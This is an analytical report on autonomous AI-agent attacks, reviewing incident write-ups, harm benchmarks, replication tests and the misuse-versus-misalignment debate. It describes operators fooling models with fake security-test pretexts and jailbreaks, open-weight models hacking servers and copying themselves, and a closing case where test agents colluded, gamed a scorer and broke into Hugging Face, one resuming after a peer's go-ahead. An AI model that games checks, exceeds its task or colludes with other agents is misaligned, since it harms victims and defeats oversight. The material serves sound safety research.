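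According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, the autonomous session that Unit 42 recovered took place on 5 May 2026. That session failed, and the damage in the campaign came from attacks that the hacker ran by hand. Unit 42 called the campaign's impacts "limited" but said the workflow confirmed "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". The session shows that the agent could plan and attempt an attack from start to finish without help, but not that it could succeed, which is what matters for an inability argument.

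A separate campaign used the same program against Thailand's Ministry of Finance. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes how the security firm Hunt.io found open directories on a server in Hong Kong in July 2026 and saw an agent exploring the ministry's network. The operator had supplied attack code and stolen credentials. Unlike Unit 42, Hunt.io caught an unattended agent partway through what looks like a working operation, but the agent was again building on access that a person had provided.

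Symantec's case leaves the least to human operators, at least in the agent's written instructions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the company explains that it set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's agent tried to use the decoy for free computing power and, in doing so, sent it a complete set of instructions. The instructions listed about 74 tools and permitted up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including finding targets, stealing credentials, and installing cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines.

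The decoy never ran any of the tools, so Symantec learned what the operator wanted but not what the agent could achieve. The operator set the ceiling of 100,000 actions, and nobody observed an agent taking that many. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but they came from tens of thousands of addresses, and this agent did not make all of them. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not report how many victims the agent had compromised.

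Google has made the strongest claim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers a framework that Google calls exploit_agent. The framework uses several language models to look for flaws that software makers have fixed but some websites haven't patched, then writes and launches an attack without human approval. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google as saying this was the first time it had seen attackers fully automate finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop".

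Google found the framework on an exposed server, together with data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. It is unclear whether the framework stole the data. NDTV points out that Google did not explicitly connect the data to any attack the framework had produced and gave no number of victims. A person might have used the same server for ordinary attacks, as the hacker in Unit 42's case did.

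Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee goes further than that evidence. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, she describes the case as an attacker using language models to find a flaw, write the attack and gain access to organisations. She may have seen evidence that Google has not published. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, is more cautious in the same article. He describes a system that could turn a newly released fix into "an attempted break-in" with nobody directing the individual steps, but he doesn't claim that the attempts succeeded.

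Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of the report, or between February and May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The frameworks it has seen so far mostly exploit simple, known weaknesses, and their operators accept being easier to detect in exchange for speed. That fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection.

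### What investigators saw and what they inferred

| Case | What the human supplied | What the agent decided | What came of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Targets, attack framework, approval at key points | Most steps between approvals | A handful of confirmed intrusions from about 30 targets | Anthropic's view of its own service |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | Victim, servers, stolen credentials | Most steps after the break-in, and repairs to its own errors | Encryption and destruction, with no working way to collect a ransom | Sysdig's analysis; Expel disputes how autonomous the attack was |
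| DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, May 2026 | Set-up, models, attacks by hand | Which flaws to pursue | Autonomous session failed; limited harm from manual attacks | Files that the agent exposed |
| Online shops, autumn 2026 | Short instructions, servers, models | Nearly all the work on each site | More than 100 reported breaches from over 1,200 sites | Live observation; Reuters and some victims corroborate it |
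| Symantec's decoy, summer 2026 | Goals, tools, a ceiling of 100,000 actions | By design, every action | Unknown | Instructions only |
| BOSSAI, 2026 | Tasks, coordination, infrastructure | Steps within each task | Confirmed breaches in several countries | More than 90,000 files on an exposed server |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Framework, models, probably the kind of target | Which flaws to attack, how and when | Stolen data on the server, of uncertain origin | Files on an exposed server |

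Four of these seven cases were discovered because an operator or an agent left a server open. Such a server is excellent evidence of what the operator prepared but much poorer evidence of results, since a log may contain an agent's false claims and a file of stolen data doesn't show who or what stole it. NorForge had the advantage of watching the agents while they worked, and that was the only case in which journalists then went to the victims.

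The sample is also skewed. An operator who closely supervises an agent would probably notice that it had opened its files to the internet, so loosely supervised agents may be overrepresented. Careful groups with private tools would be underrepresented, regardless of how they use AI. Nobody can therefore estimate from these cases what share of attacks is now autonomous.

Most of the sources sell protection against the kind of attacks they describe. Unit 42 follows its claim about autonomous capability directly with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that protect against such threats. Sysdig, Acronis, Symantec and Google also sell security products or services. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because its report makes its model look capable but its safeguards look weak. Outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate against Anthropic's records.

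Commercial interest helps to explain why Anthropic, Sysdig, Bitdefender and Google each announced a "first" within about a year, each defined a little differently. It doesn't make a report false, and Expel, which also sells security services, argued for less alarm. The details in these reports deserve more trust than the labels, particularly where the details count against the label, as with Unit 42's "limited impacts".

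### What humans still contribute

People still choose the target, or at least the kind of target. GTG-1002's operators picked organisations, and the hacker who attacked online shops picked an industry and four countries. Data from the exploit_agent server suggests that its operator was interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Only in Symantec's case do the instructions seem to have been broad enough to leave the choice almost entirely to the agent. Choosing a victim takes a motive but little skill, so having to choose one hardly limits an unskilled attacker.

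Infrastructure takes more effort, since someone has to rent servers, install the agents and pay for computing power, and several operators handled it badly. The exposed Cairn installations contained passwords and access keys, and a scanning tool confirmed that 11% of the secrets it found still worked. Agents can add to the exposure, as Hermes Agent did when it exposed its own operator. The agent whose instructions Symantec captured looked for other people's AI services to run on, which could spare its operator part of the cost. If the design works, an operator would need to supply little more than the first machine.

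Getting a model to cooperate has probably taken operators the most ingenuity. GTG-1002 persuaded Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and Aur0ra's hacker told Cursor's agent that the attack was a simulation. The instructions Symantec captured disguised credential theft as routine software development. BOSSAI's operator had less success. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws, so the operator moved towards weaker models on rented hardware.

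Those refusals slowed one attacker but didn't stop the campaign. A developer can train its own model to refuse, but that has no effect on a rival's model running in the developer's agent software. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker used OpenAI's Codex software to run a DeepSeek model, and the hacker who attacked online shops seems to have done the same with Claude Code. The work attackers put into defeating refusals also doesn't support an inability argument, because such an argument sets refusals aside.

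Of the work human operators do, software is most visibly taking over coordination. BOSSAI's operator passed work between 12 agents that could not communicate with one another. Cairn divides up the tasks itself and gives the agents a shared board for their results. Acronis's researchers compared the BOSSAI set-up to systems that many professionals struggle to build, whereas anyone can download Cairn. Its developer says it was never meant for hacking. Checking results is harder to hand over to software. An operator with a hundred easily gained footholds can tolerate some false reports, but a spy with one important target can't. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's claims themselves.

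Evaluators should therefore give an agent what operators have been giving theirs: a target or a scope, working accounts, servers, and software for coordinating several agents. In some cases the operator also supplied stolen credentials, so a test that starts outside the network will underestimate what an agent could do for an attacker who is already inside.

Turning access into money still seems to need a person. JadePuffer's agent demanded a ransom that nobody could have paid. A person directed every step of Aur0ra's work, and the group named at least one victim on its leak site, which usually means that the hackers demanded a ransom and didn't get it. Among the other Cairn users whom Fagerland watched, one stole a large set of credit card data and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Symantec's agent would come closest to not needing a person, since software that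 earns cryptocurrency requires no buyer or negotiation. Spies and saboteurs don't need to turn access into money, because they want the stolen data or the damage itself.

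## Long harmful tasks outside cyberattack

An agent can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself because every step takes place on a computer. To make a biological weapon, someone has to handle the materials or pay a laboratory to do it. Fraud and harassment are closer to cyberattack because most of the work is finding people and writing to them. A developer's need for evidence about autonomy therefore depends partly on how much of the harmful task is physical.

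### Biology still needs human hands

The best evidence on the physical part comes from the randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

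The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within chance, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rate they saw in the group without models, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

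They then pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range, given the analysis's assumptions. An inability argument depends on the upper end of the range, so a developer could use this trial to argue that the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's chances, but not that they added nothing.

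The models helped most with getting started. The group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach manual skills better than reading text. If so, a model could get much better at planning without removing the obstacle of manual skill.

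Models appear to help more with writing protocols than with laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with non-experts with only the internet. The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between model use and success in the one task where they looked for it. The institute had not yet published most of its laboratory results, so it is hard to say why the findings differ.

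None of this tests an agent that directs the work. Participants in the trial asked a model questions but directed the work themselves. They didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Much of that work is planning and correspondence, which an agent might do better than a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, or as an estimate for models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. The models are also old now. The newest one in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants four days before it ended.

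In a delegated project, the agent would make the plan, and either the operator would follow its instructions at the bench or the agent would commission a laboratory to do the work. Tests of autonomy can cover the digital stages. According to the UK AI Security Institute, agents in 2025 could find the data for one kind of DNA design from high-level instructions but struggled to finish the design, for example by putting the parts in the wrong order. The same difficulty in connecting steps held back agents in cyberattacks, and it may not last.

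But a developer would still have to measure what people can do in the laboratory, because a project fails if the person can't carry out the plan. The most useful test would be a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues in which an agent ran the project and the novice did the manual work.

### Fraud and other online harms

Most tests of agents outside cyberattack and biology measure whether the agent complies with harmful requests. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and email an order. The tools are simulated, so no email goes out. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such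 as whether the email asks for a passport. The agent earns partial credit for each check it passes.

A low score could mean that the agent refused or that it tried and failed. To tell these apart, Andriushchenko and colleagues have another language model check everything the agent writes for refusals, since an agent sometimes starts a task and then refuses to continue. They can then score the agent on only the tasks it didn't refuse. Each task also has a harmless version, which shows what the agent can do when it has little reason to refuse. The harmless version of the passport task is to email a consulate about a lost passport.

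*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. With a general-purpose jailbreak, the figure rose to 73% and the refusal rate fell from 49% to 14%. Because the tasks allow partial credit, these completion figures are probably average scores rather than shares of tasks finished. If refused tasks earned nothing, GPT-4o averaged about 85% on the tasks it attempted after the jailbreak (0.73 ÷ 0.86). The 85% figure is the relevant one for an inability argument, which is about what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

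The tasks are short, though, requiring between two and eight tools each and about three and a half on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues call them relatively easy and don't claim that completing them demonstrates dangerous capabilities from start to finish. An agent that can email a forger might still be unable to run a forgery business.

Later tests are more realistic. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tests agents in a real computer environment on 104 harmful tasks, many related to security. A program checks the result, such as whether a firewall is off. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the tasks without any special jailbreak. Some models that refused common malicious requests as chatbots gave unsafe responses as agents.

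*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) had agents operate phones with live apps, while the researchers intercepted the last action of each task. Four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the tasks and almost never refused. In a larger comparison of nine agents on 144 tasks, they did best at fraud and scams, because many of these tasks consist of ordinary actions such as sending a message or posting contact details. A developer can hardly make an agent bad at this sort of fraud without also making it bad at using a phone. The agents were much worse at unfair competition, where one succeeded 8.3% of the time.

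A realistic test can still be short, and researchers have lengthened these tests in different ways. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) adds padding to AgentHarm's prompts, which gives the agent more to read but no more to do. *AgentHazard* (2026) uses tasks in which each step looks plausible and only the whole sequence is harmful. This is a good test of whether an agent recognises where its work is leading, but an agent can fail to recognise that even in a fairly short task. The design closest to a long fraud is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), where 36 volunteers each exchanged messages for a week with a person and with an AI partner. The agent had to sustain each relationship but didn't have to plan it, because both partners followed an agenda that the researchers had based on the methods of romance scammers.

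For single, ordinary frauds, then, a developer doesn't need long autonomy tests, because the short ones already refute the claim that agents can't commit them. The developer would need long tests to claim that an agent couldn't run a fraud operation for months, choosing victims, moving money and adapting when banks block its accounts. None of these benchmarks comes close to testing that.

### Whether delegation creates more offenders

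The amount of fraud depends on how many people are willing to commit it, as well as on what agents can do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten private die rolls and received one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a machine and instructed it in one of three ways. The honesty rates were almost the same in two experiments, one with 597 participants and one with 801:

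| What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. People who write the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" have to admit to cheating, whereas those who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and not think about it.

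The drop from 75% to 15% may exaggerate how much people's intentions changed. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Random choice can't explain the whole result, because the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported.

People also give today's agents their goals in words rather than by setting a dial. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about 25% asked for any cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending on average that a machine declare 83% of their income and a human agent 85%.

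Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Köbis and colleagues paid people to follow the instructions, yet these people carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating. The language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating, added to the user's own message, but an attacker running an open-weight model would leave the ban out.

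These experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more. But general instructions may not be enough. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that safety prompts reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% in SafePro, a 2026 benchmark of professional tasks.

Obedient agents matter because a crime that needs helpers can fail when one of them refuses. If a scheme needs three people and each independently has a 40% chance of agreeing, all three will agree about 6% of the time (0.4³). If it instead uses three AI agents that each independently comply 95% of the time, all three will comply about 86% of the time. The gap would be smaller in practice because real criminals look for willing helpers and can ask again. But finding such people takes time and risks exposure.

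Capability tests don't measure how many people will try to cause harm, although the expected damage depends on that number. If delegation makes cheating feel less dishonest, or removes the need for accomplices, the number of attackers could rise even if the model gets no more capable. A developer who reuses last year's estimate of the number of attackers would then underestimate the damage.

It is uncertain how far this effect extends to serious crime. The participants were cheating for a few cents, and 74% of those in the language-based experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future. The effect seems most plausible for tax evasion, fake reviews and small frauds, where many people are tempted but want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. Someone who sets out to kill thousands of people has no such self-image to protect. For catastrophic misuse, the greater concern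 is probably that AI agents could replace human accomplices who might have refused to help.

### Replication at an operator's request

An agent that can copy itself onto other machines would let one operator start more attacks than they could pay for or supervise. The UK AI Security Institute treats replication as a loss-of-control risk and defines it as a model copying itself without an explicit request. But its tests assign the model replication tasks and measure whether it can do them, so the results show what an agent could do for an operator who asks and are only indirect evidence of what it might do unasked. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

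The tests come from RepliBench, the institute's 20 evaluations of the skills needed for replication. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. On the 11 evaluations that the institute tracks over time, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

These are simplified versions of the real tasks, and the institute says that succeeding at them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. An agent would also have to do the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and its failures would compound as they do in a long cyberattack. The models were best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. An operator who supplies money and computers therefore helps mainly with what the models already do best,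 unless that person also helps install the copies.

A later experiment combined the stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, each of three open-weight models broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy of itself there, including its weights and the software it needed to act. The copies then did the same to new targets. Unlike the agents in earlier demonstrations, which were given access to the target machine, these agents had to gain it themselves.

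The experiment refutes any general claim that open-weight models can't replicate from one machine to another. Because the servers were vulnerable, it doesn't show how often agents would succeed against well-maintained machines. Whoever launches a replicating agent may not be able to stop it, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. A misuse case for an open-weight model therefore needs replication tests even if the developer has good evidence that the model would never copy itself unasked.

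## Whether to keep the division between misuse and misalignment

Some researchers conclude that people should stop dividing threats into misuse and misalignment, because the same tests of autonomy are relevant to both hostile users and hostile models. Others keep the division because someone still has to decide whom to act against and how, regardless of how the agent behaves.

### The argument for a single category

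In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People misuse AI tools by using them directly, but they misuse AI agents by telling them to go off and do something. Ngo argues that the process after that looks much the same as when an AI system acts on its own aims, "except for the very first bit".

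He makes a technical argument and a governance argument. The technical one is that anyone who works hard at preventing misuse will end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. He pairs up the problems:

| Against a misaligned system | Against a malicious person | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what the system does | Monitoring what users do with it | Much of the same infrastructure |
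| Spotting a system that only seems to share its developer's aims and will later change course | Spotting a backdoor that someone planted | Certain inputs set off radically different behaviour |
| Stopping AI systems from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks | An input leads a system to do something bad |

The second pair is the most convincing, because developers can search for the triggering input in the same way whether training or a saboteur created it. The first is weaker than it looks, because the developer has to respond differently to the two problems even if the same monitor detects both. Closing a customer's account ends that customer's misuse, but a fault in the model will still be there for other customers.

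Ngo thinks that for governance, which actor is involved matters more than whether the problem is misuse or misalignment. He points out that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually treat these weapons as a misuse problem and picture terrorists. Concern about terrorists suggests restricting the release of model weights. But states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, and open models might help defenders, so concern about states could favor releasing the weights. The actor also matters for misalignment. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that an AI company has deployed to a million people, or one in use throughout a major military.

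He therefore proposes to talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. He says engineers and policymakers usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

The essay *AI-enabled coups* supports him on the largest threats. It argues that the ways a small group could seize power with AI carry over "like-for-like" to an AI takeover, and that many of the remedies overlap, such as auditing models for secret loyalties and preventing insiders from tampering with training. It also suggests that warnings about coups might persuade people to slow AI development if the evidence for misalignment is too weak to persuade them. That works only if people see coups and misalignment as different dangers, so the essay also gives a reason to keep the words "misuse"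 and "misalignment" in public debate.

Ngo's category also leaves out the recorded attacks. The hacker who sent agents against 1,200 online shops was apparently trying to get into their payment systems, not to gain power. Ngo could widen the definition to cover any illegitimate aim, but it would then include anyone who uses a chatbot for fraud and no longer single out the threats he cares about.

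### Harm with mixed motives

Another argument for dropping the division is that no clear line separates an agent that follows orders from one that acts on its own. Three hypothetical agents illustrate this. A shopkeeper tells the first to improve the shop's ratings, and it writes fake reviews. An extortion gang tells the second to draw up a plan and wait for approval, but it first tests the plan on a small clinic. A hobbyist tells the third to decide for itself what is worth doing, and it starts acquiring other people's computers.

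Each of the three agents follows an instruction but also does something the instruction didn't mention. The gang's agent is the hardest to classify. The gang is malicious, so the case looks like misuse, but none of its members wanted to harm the clinic. The third agent comes closest to the popular picture of a rogue AI, although it did exactly what its user asked.

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a case that would be hard to label as either misuse or misalignment even if one knew what everyone wanted. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that devises business strategy and would make his business thrive. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. The AI systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe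 on keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

The strange values that prevail belong to the AI systems, which suggests misalignment, but they prevail only because people like Bob knowingly chose that outcome, which suggests misuse. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, the outcome may have been an accident. Grace concludes that it needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI system, and that this is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

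But Bob is quite different from the operator of a delegated attack, because he accepts a distant harm to other people in order to get something he wants, whereas the operator orders the harm. Grace's case is therefore a stronger objection to using the labels for slow, economy-wide damage than to using them for an attack on a particular victim.

The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* objects to a closely related pair of terms for existential risks ("x-risks") from AI, such as human extinction. It argues that most of this risk is structural, like climate change, and comes from people whose incentives push them to deploy AI recklessly. Calling the result an accident excuses those people, while calling it misuse implies that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do.

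Several readers replied that "accident" doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Someone proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness" instead, but another reader objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the term was about somebody else. One reader wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI system that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because those people wanted it to. In this reader's experience, newcomers assume the second case even after many corrections.

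Two of the replies apply directly to delegation. One reader suggested that if someone tries to become dictator with an AI system and can't control it, the disaster should count as an accident, because what a person wanted makes no difference if they can't achieve it. Another imagined a war in which the AI systems of both sides wipe out humanity in the crossfire, though each side only wanted to win. The post's author answered that intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications", which describes a delegated goal well. The operator who attacked the online shops can't have had a view on most of what the agents then did, so for many of those actions there may be no answer to whether the operator intended them.

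### What the division is meant to do

Shah and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They divide threats by the measures that address them, and they say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", so a case that involves both misuse and misalignment is not a counterexample. To refute them, a critic would have to show that the measures against misuse and the measures against misalignment are the same.

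Defenses against misuse and misalignment partly overlap, since both include monitoring and access control. But restricting a model to vetted customers does little if the model itself has bad aims, and better human oversight during training does little against a customer who has them.

Of the measures against misuse, those that act on people have the fewest counterparts among measures against misalignment. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the problem of malicious people having powerful AI systems aligned to them. A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The paper proposes that governments keep such people away from the large computing clusters they would need to build very capable systems of their own, and limit the open release of the most powerful models so that nobody can remove the safeguards. It also proposes deterring misuse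 with criminal penalties and making society harder to attack.

Of these, only repairing flaws works equally well against a rogue agent, since a repaired flaw is closed to everyone. The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, but it can still deter the operator, even one who does little after launch, because someone had to rent the servers and pay for the model. Investigators traced several of the recorded operations through files that the operator or the agent had left exposed, although arresting a server's owner takes much more than finding the server.

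*Alignment is not all you need* gives another reason to keep the terms apart. It sketches a view in which existing interventions, including those that already stop bioterrorists, can deal with most misuse, while nobody is sure how to solve misalignment after years of trying. If that view is right, merging the terms would hide which problem lacks a solution. The optimism about misuse seems less justified for delegated attacks, because agents can replace accomplices who might have refused.

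Keeping the division may also help draw policymakers' attention to misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that policymakers are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment. If the two shared a name, policymakers might go on thinking about criminals and assume they had covered both. That would be a good reason to keep a separate word for misalignment even if the boundary were very blurred, although the incidents of summer 2026 have made the danger of misalignment much better known.

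One forum reply used guns to make the practical case for keeping the division. Better safety procedures can prevent deaths from mistaking a real gun for a prop, better laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better international relations can prevent wars. The post's author conceded that the distinction might be useful in "some very limited contexts" but said that AI is very unlike guns. Unlike a gun, an agent with a malicious operator might choose its own targets, so safety procedures and laws can both apply to the same attack.

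### When obedience makes misuse easier

The two terms are also useful because a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make this point in *Misalignment or misuse?*, mainly about future AI systems that surpass humans at almost all mental work. If such a system doesn't share its designers' aims, it might take power for itself. If it reliably does what some group of people wants, those people could use it to dominate everyone else. That would be hard without some degree of alignment, because they couldn't steer the system through a long plan.

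Current training methods show how this could happen. Developers commonly train a model on ratings of its answers to make it more helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make it more useful to a criminal. Training for harmlessness works against this, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Researchers can also change the patterns inside a model that represent a trait such as honesty, but they can use this method to make the model less honest as well as more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that many safety researchers want systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them, but people can also redirect such systems to harmful ends.

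They argue that the trade-off is not inevitable, because it depends on whom the system serves. A system that serves only its owner puts everyone else at risk. If it gives weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally, better alignment need not make misuse more likely. They also see promise in goals with a definite end point, which give a system less reason to seek power. Another promising area is robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable under hostile or unfamiliar inputs. Research on it could block jailbreaks without making the model more obedient.

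How long the system has to stay aligned also matters. In "static" alignment, the system's goals match the current goals of the people it serves. In "dynamic" alignment, its goals change with theirs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think dynamic alignment allows more sophisticated misuse, while static alignment can turn into misalignment once people change their minds. For most delegated attacks, however, static alignment is enough. The agents that broke into online shops, for example, needed to keep the same goal for about a day.

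An agent could also resist misuse. A highly capable system with a stable aim of avoiding misuse would probably succeed most of the time, so more agency might make misuse less likely. But developers could fail to instil that aim fully, and customers may not want an assistant that resists them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect today's weaker agents to remain easy to misuse.

They have more confidence in social measures. Slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess models before release, making developers liable for harm and requiring them to know their customers could all reduce one risk without increasing the other, so they call these "uniform improvements". Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It lets more people misuse the model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating.

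They describe their case as speculative, and it covers only a few techniques. Alignment to everyone's interests also offers little protection once the weights are public, since anyone can train the model to serve them alone. Still, the trade-off shows what Ngo's proposal would lose. If an analyst tracked only the total danger from "misaligned coalitions", training that made models more obedient might appear to change nothing, even though it had reduced one danger and increased another. Ngo's examples mostly avoid this problem, because monitoring and backdoor detection help against both dangers with almost no trade-off. There is therefore a strong case for merging the categories when assessing those measures, but only a weak one when assessing obedience training.

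### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting flaws in practice software. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began quickly took part.

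The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many had no solution. The agents soon found a way to work out the expected answers without doing the exercises, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, Hugging Face mattered to the agents only as a source of information.

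That makes it hard to say who wanted the harm, since OpenAI didn't. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Greenblatt's summary of the METR findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents tried hard to fool the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

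Yet METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they tended to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because of the harm to a real company, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. A few agents refused to take part.

The incident is misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it, because the agents knowingly caused harm that their developer didn't intend. By Grace's definitions, it could as easily be an accident. She reserves "misalignment" for outcomes that the AI system wanted, and these agents accepted the break-in as a means to a better score, somewhat as Bob accepted the distant harm from his business software.

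The timeline supports Ngo's position, at least from the victim's point of view. According to METR, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. Hugging Face had to do that whether the intrusion came from a criminal or from somebody's test. Victims can be in this position for a while. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that, on the fifth day of disruption to online services, the British government had not yet said who was behind an AI-assisted attack on its benefits ministry.

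Once the source was known, the division became useful again. It was up to the developer to fix the problem, and it locked away the weights of the main model involved and delayed training runs. There was no criminal to look for. If a criminal had used a rented model to do the same thing, the police would have needed to find them, and the developer would have needed to close an account.

The incident was also less spontaneous than the phrase "rogue AI" suggests. People had told these agents to break into software and had reduced the safeguards so that they could. A delegated attack begins with much the same instruction. OpenAI had not authorised this target, so even Ngo's "very first bit" differed between the two cases only in scope.

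Deterrence doesn't separate the two categories cleanly either. Werner, a consultant at the security firm TrendMicro, argues in the opinion article *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that it is true but irrelevant that the AI acted on its own. He holds the organisation accountable for building a system that could act autonomously, testing it with fewer constraints and failing to contain it. This is the forum author's complaint about the word "accident", applied to a real case. Liability can deter careless testing even though the law can't deter the agents themselves.

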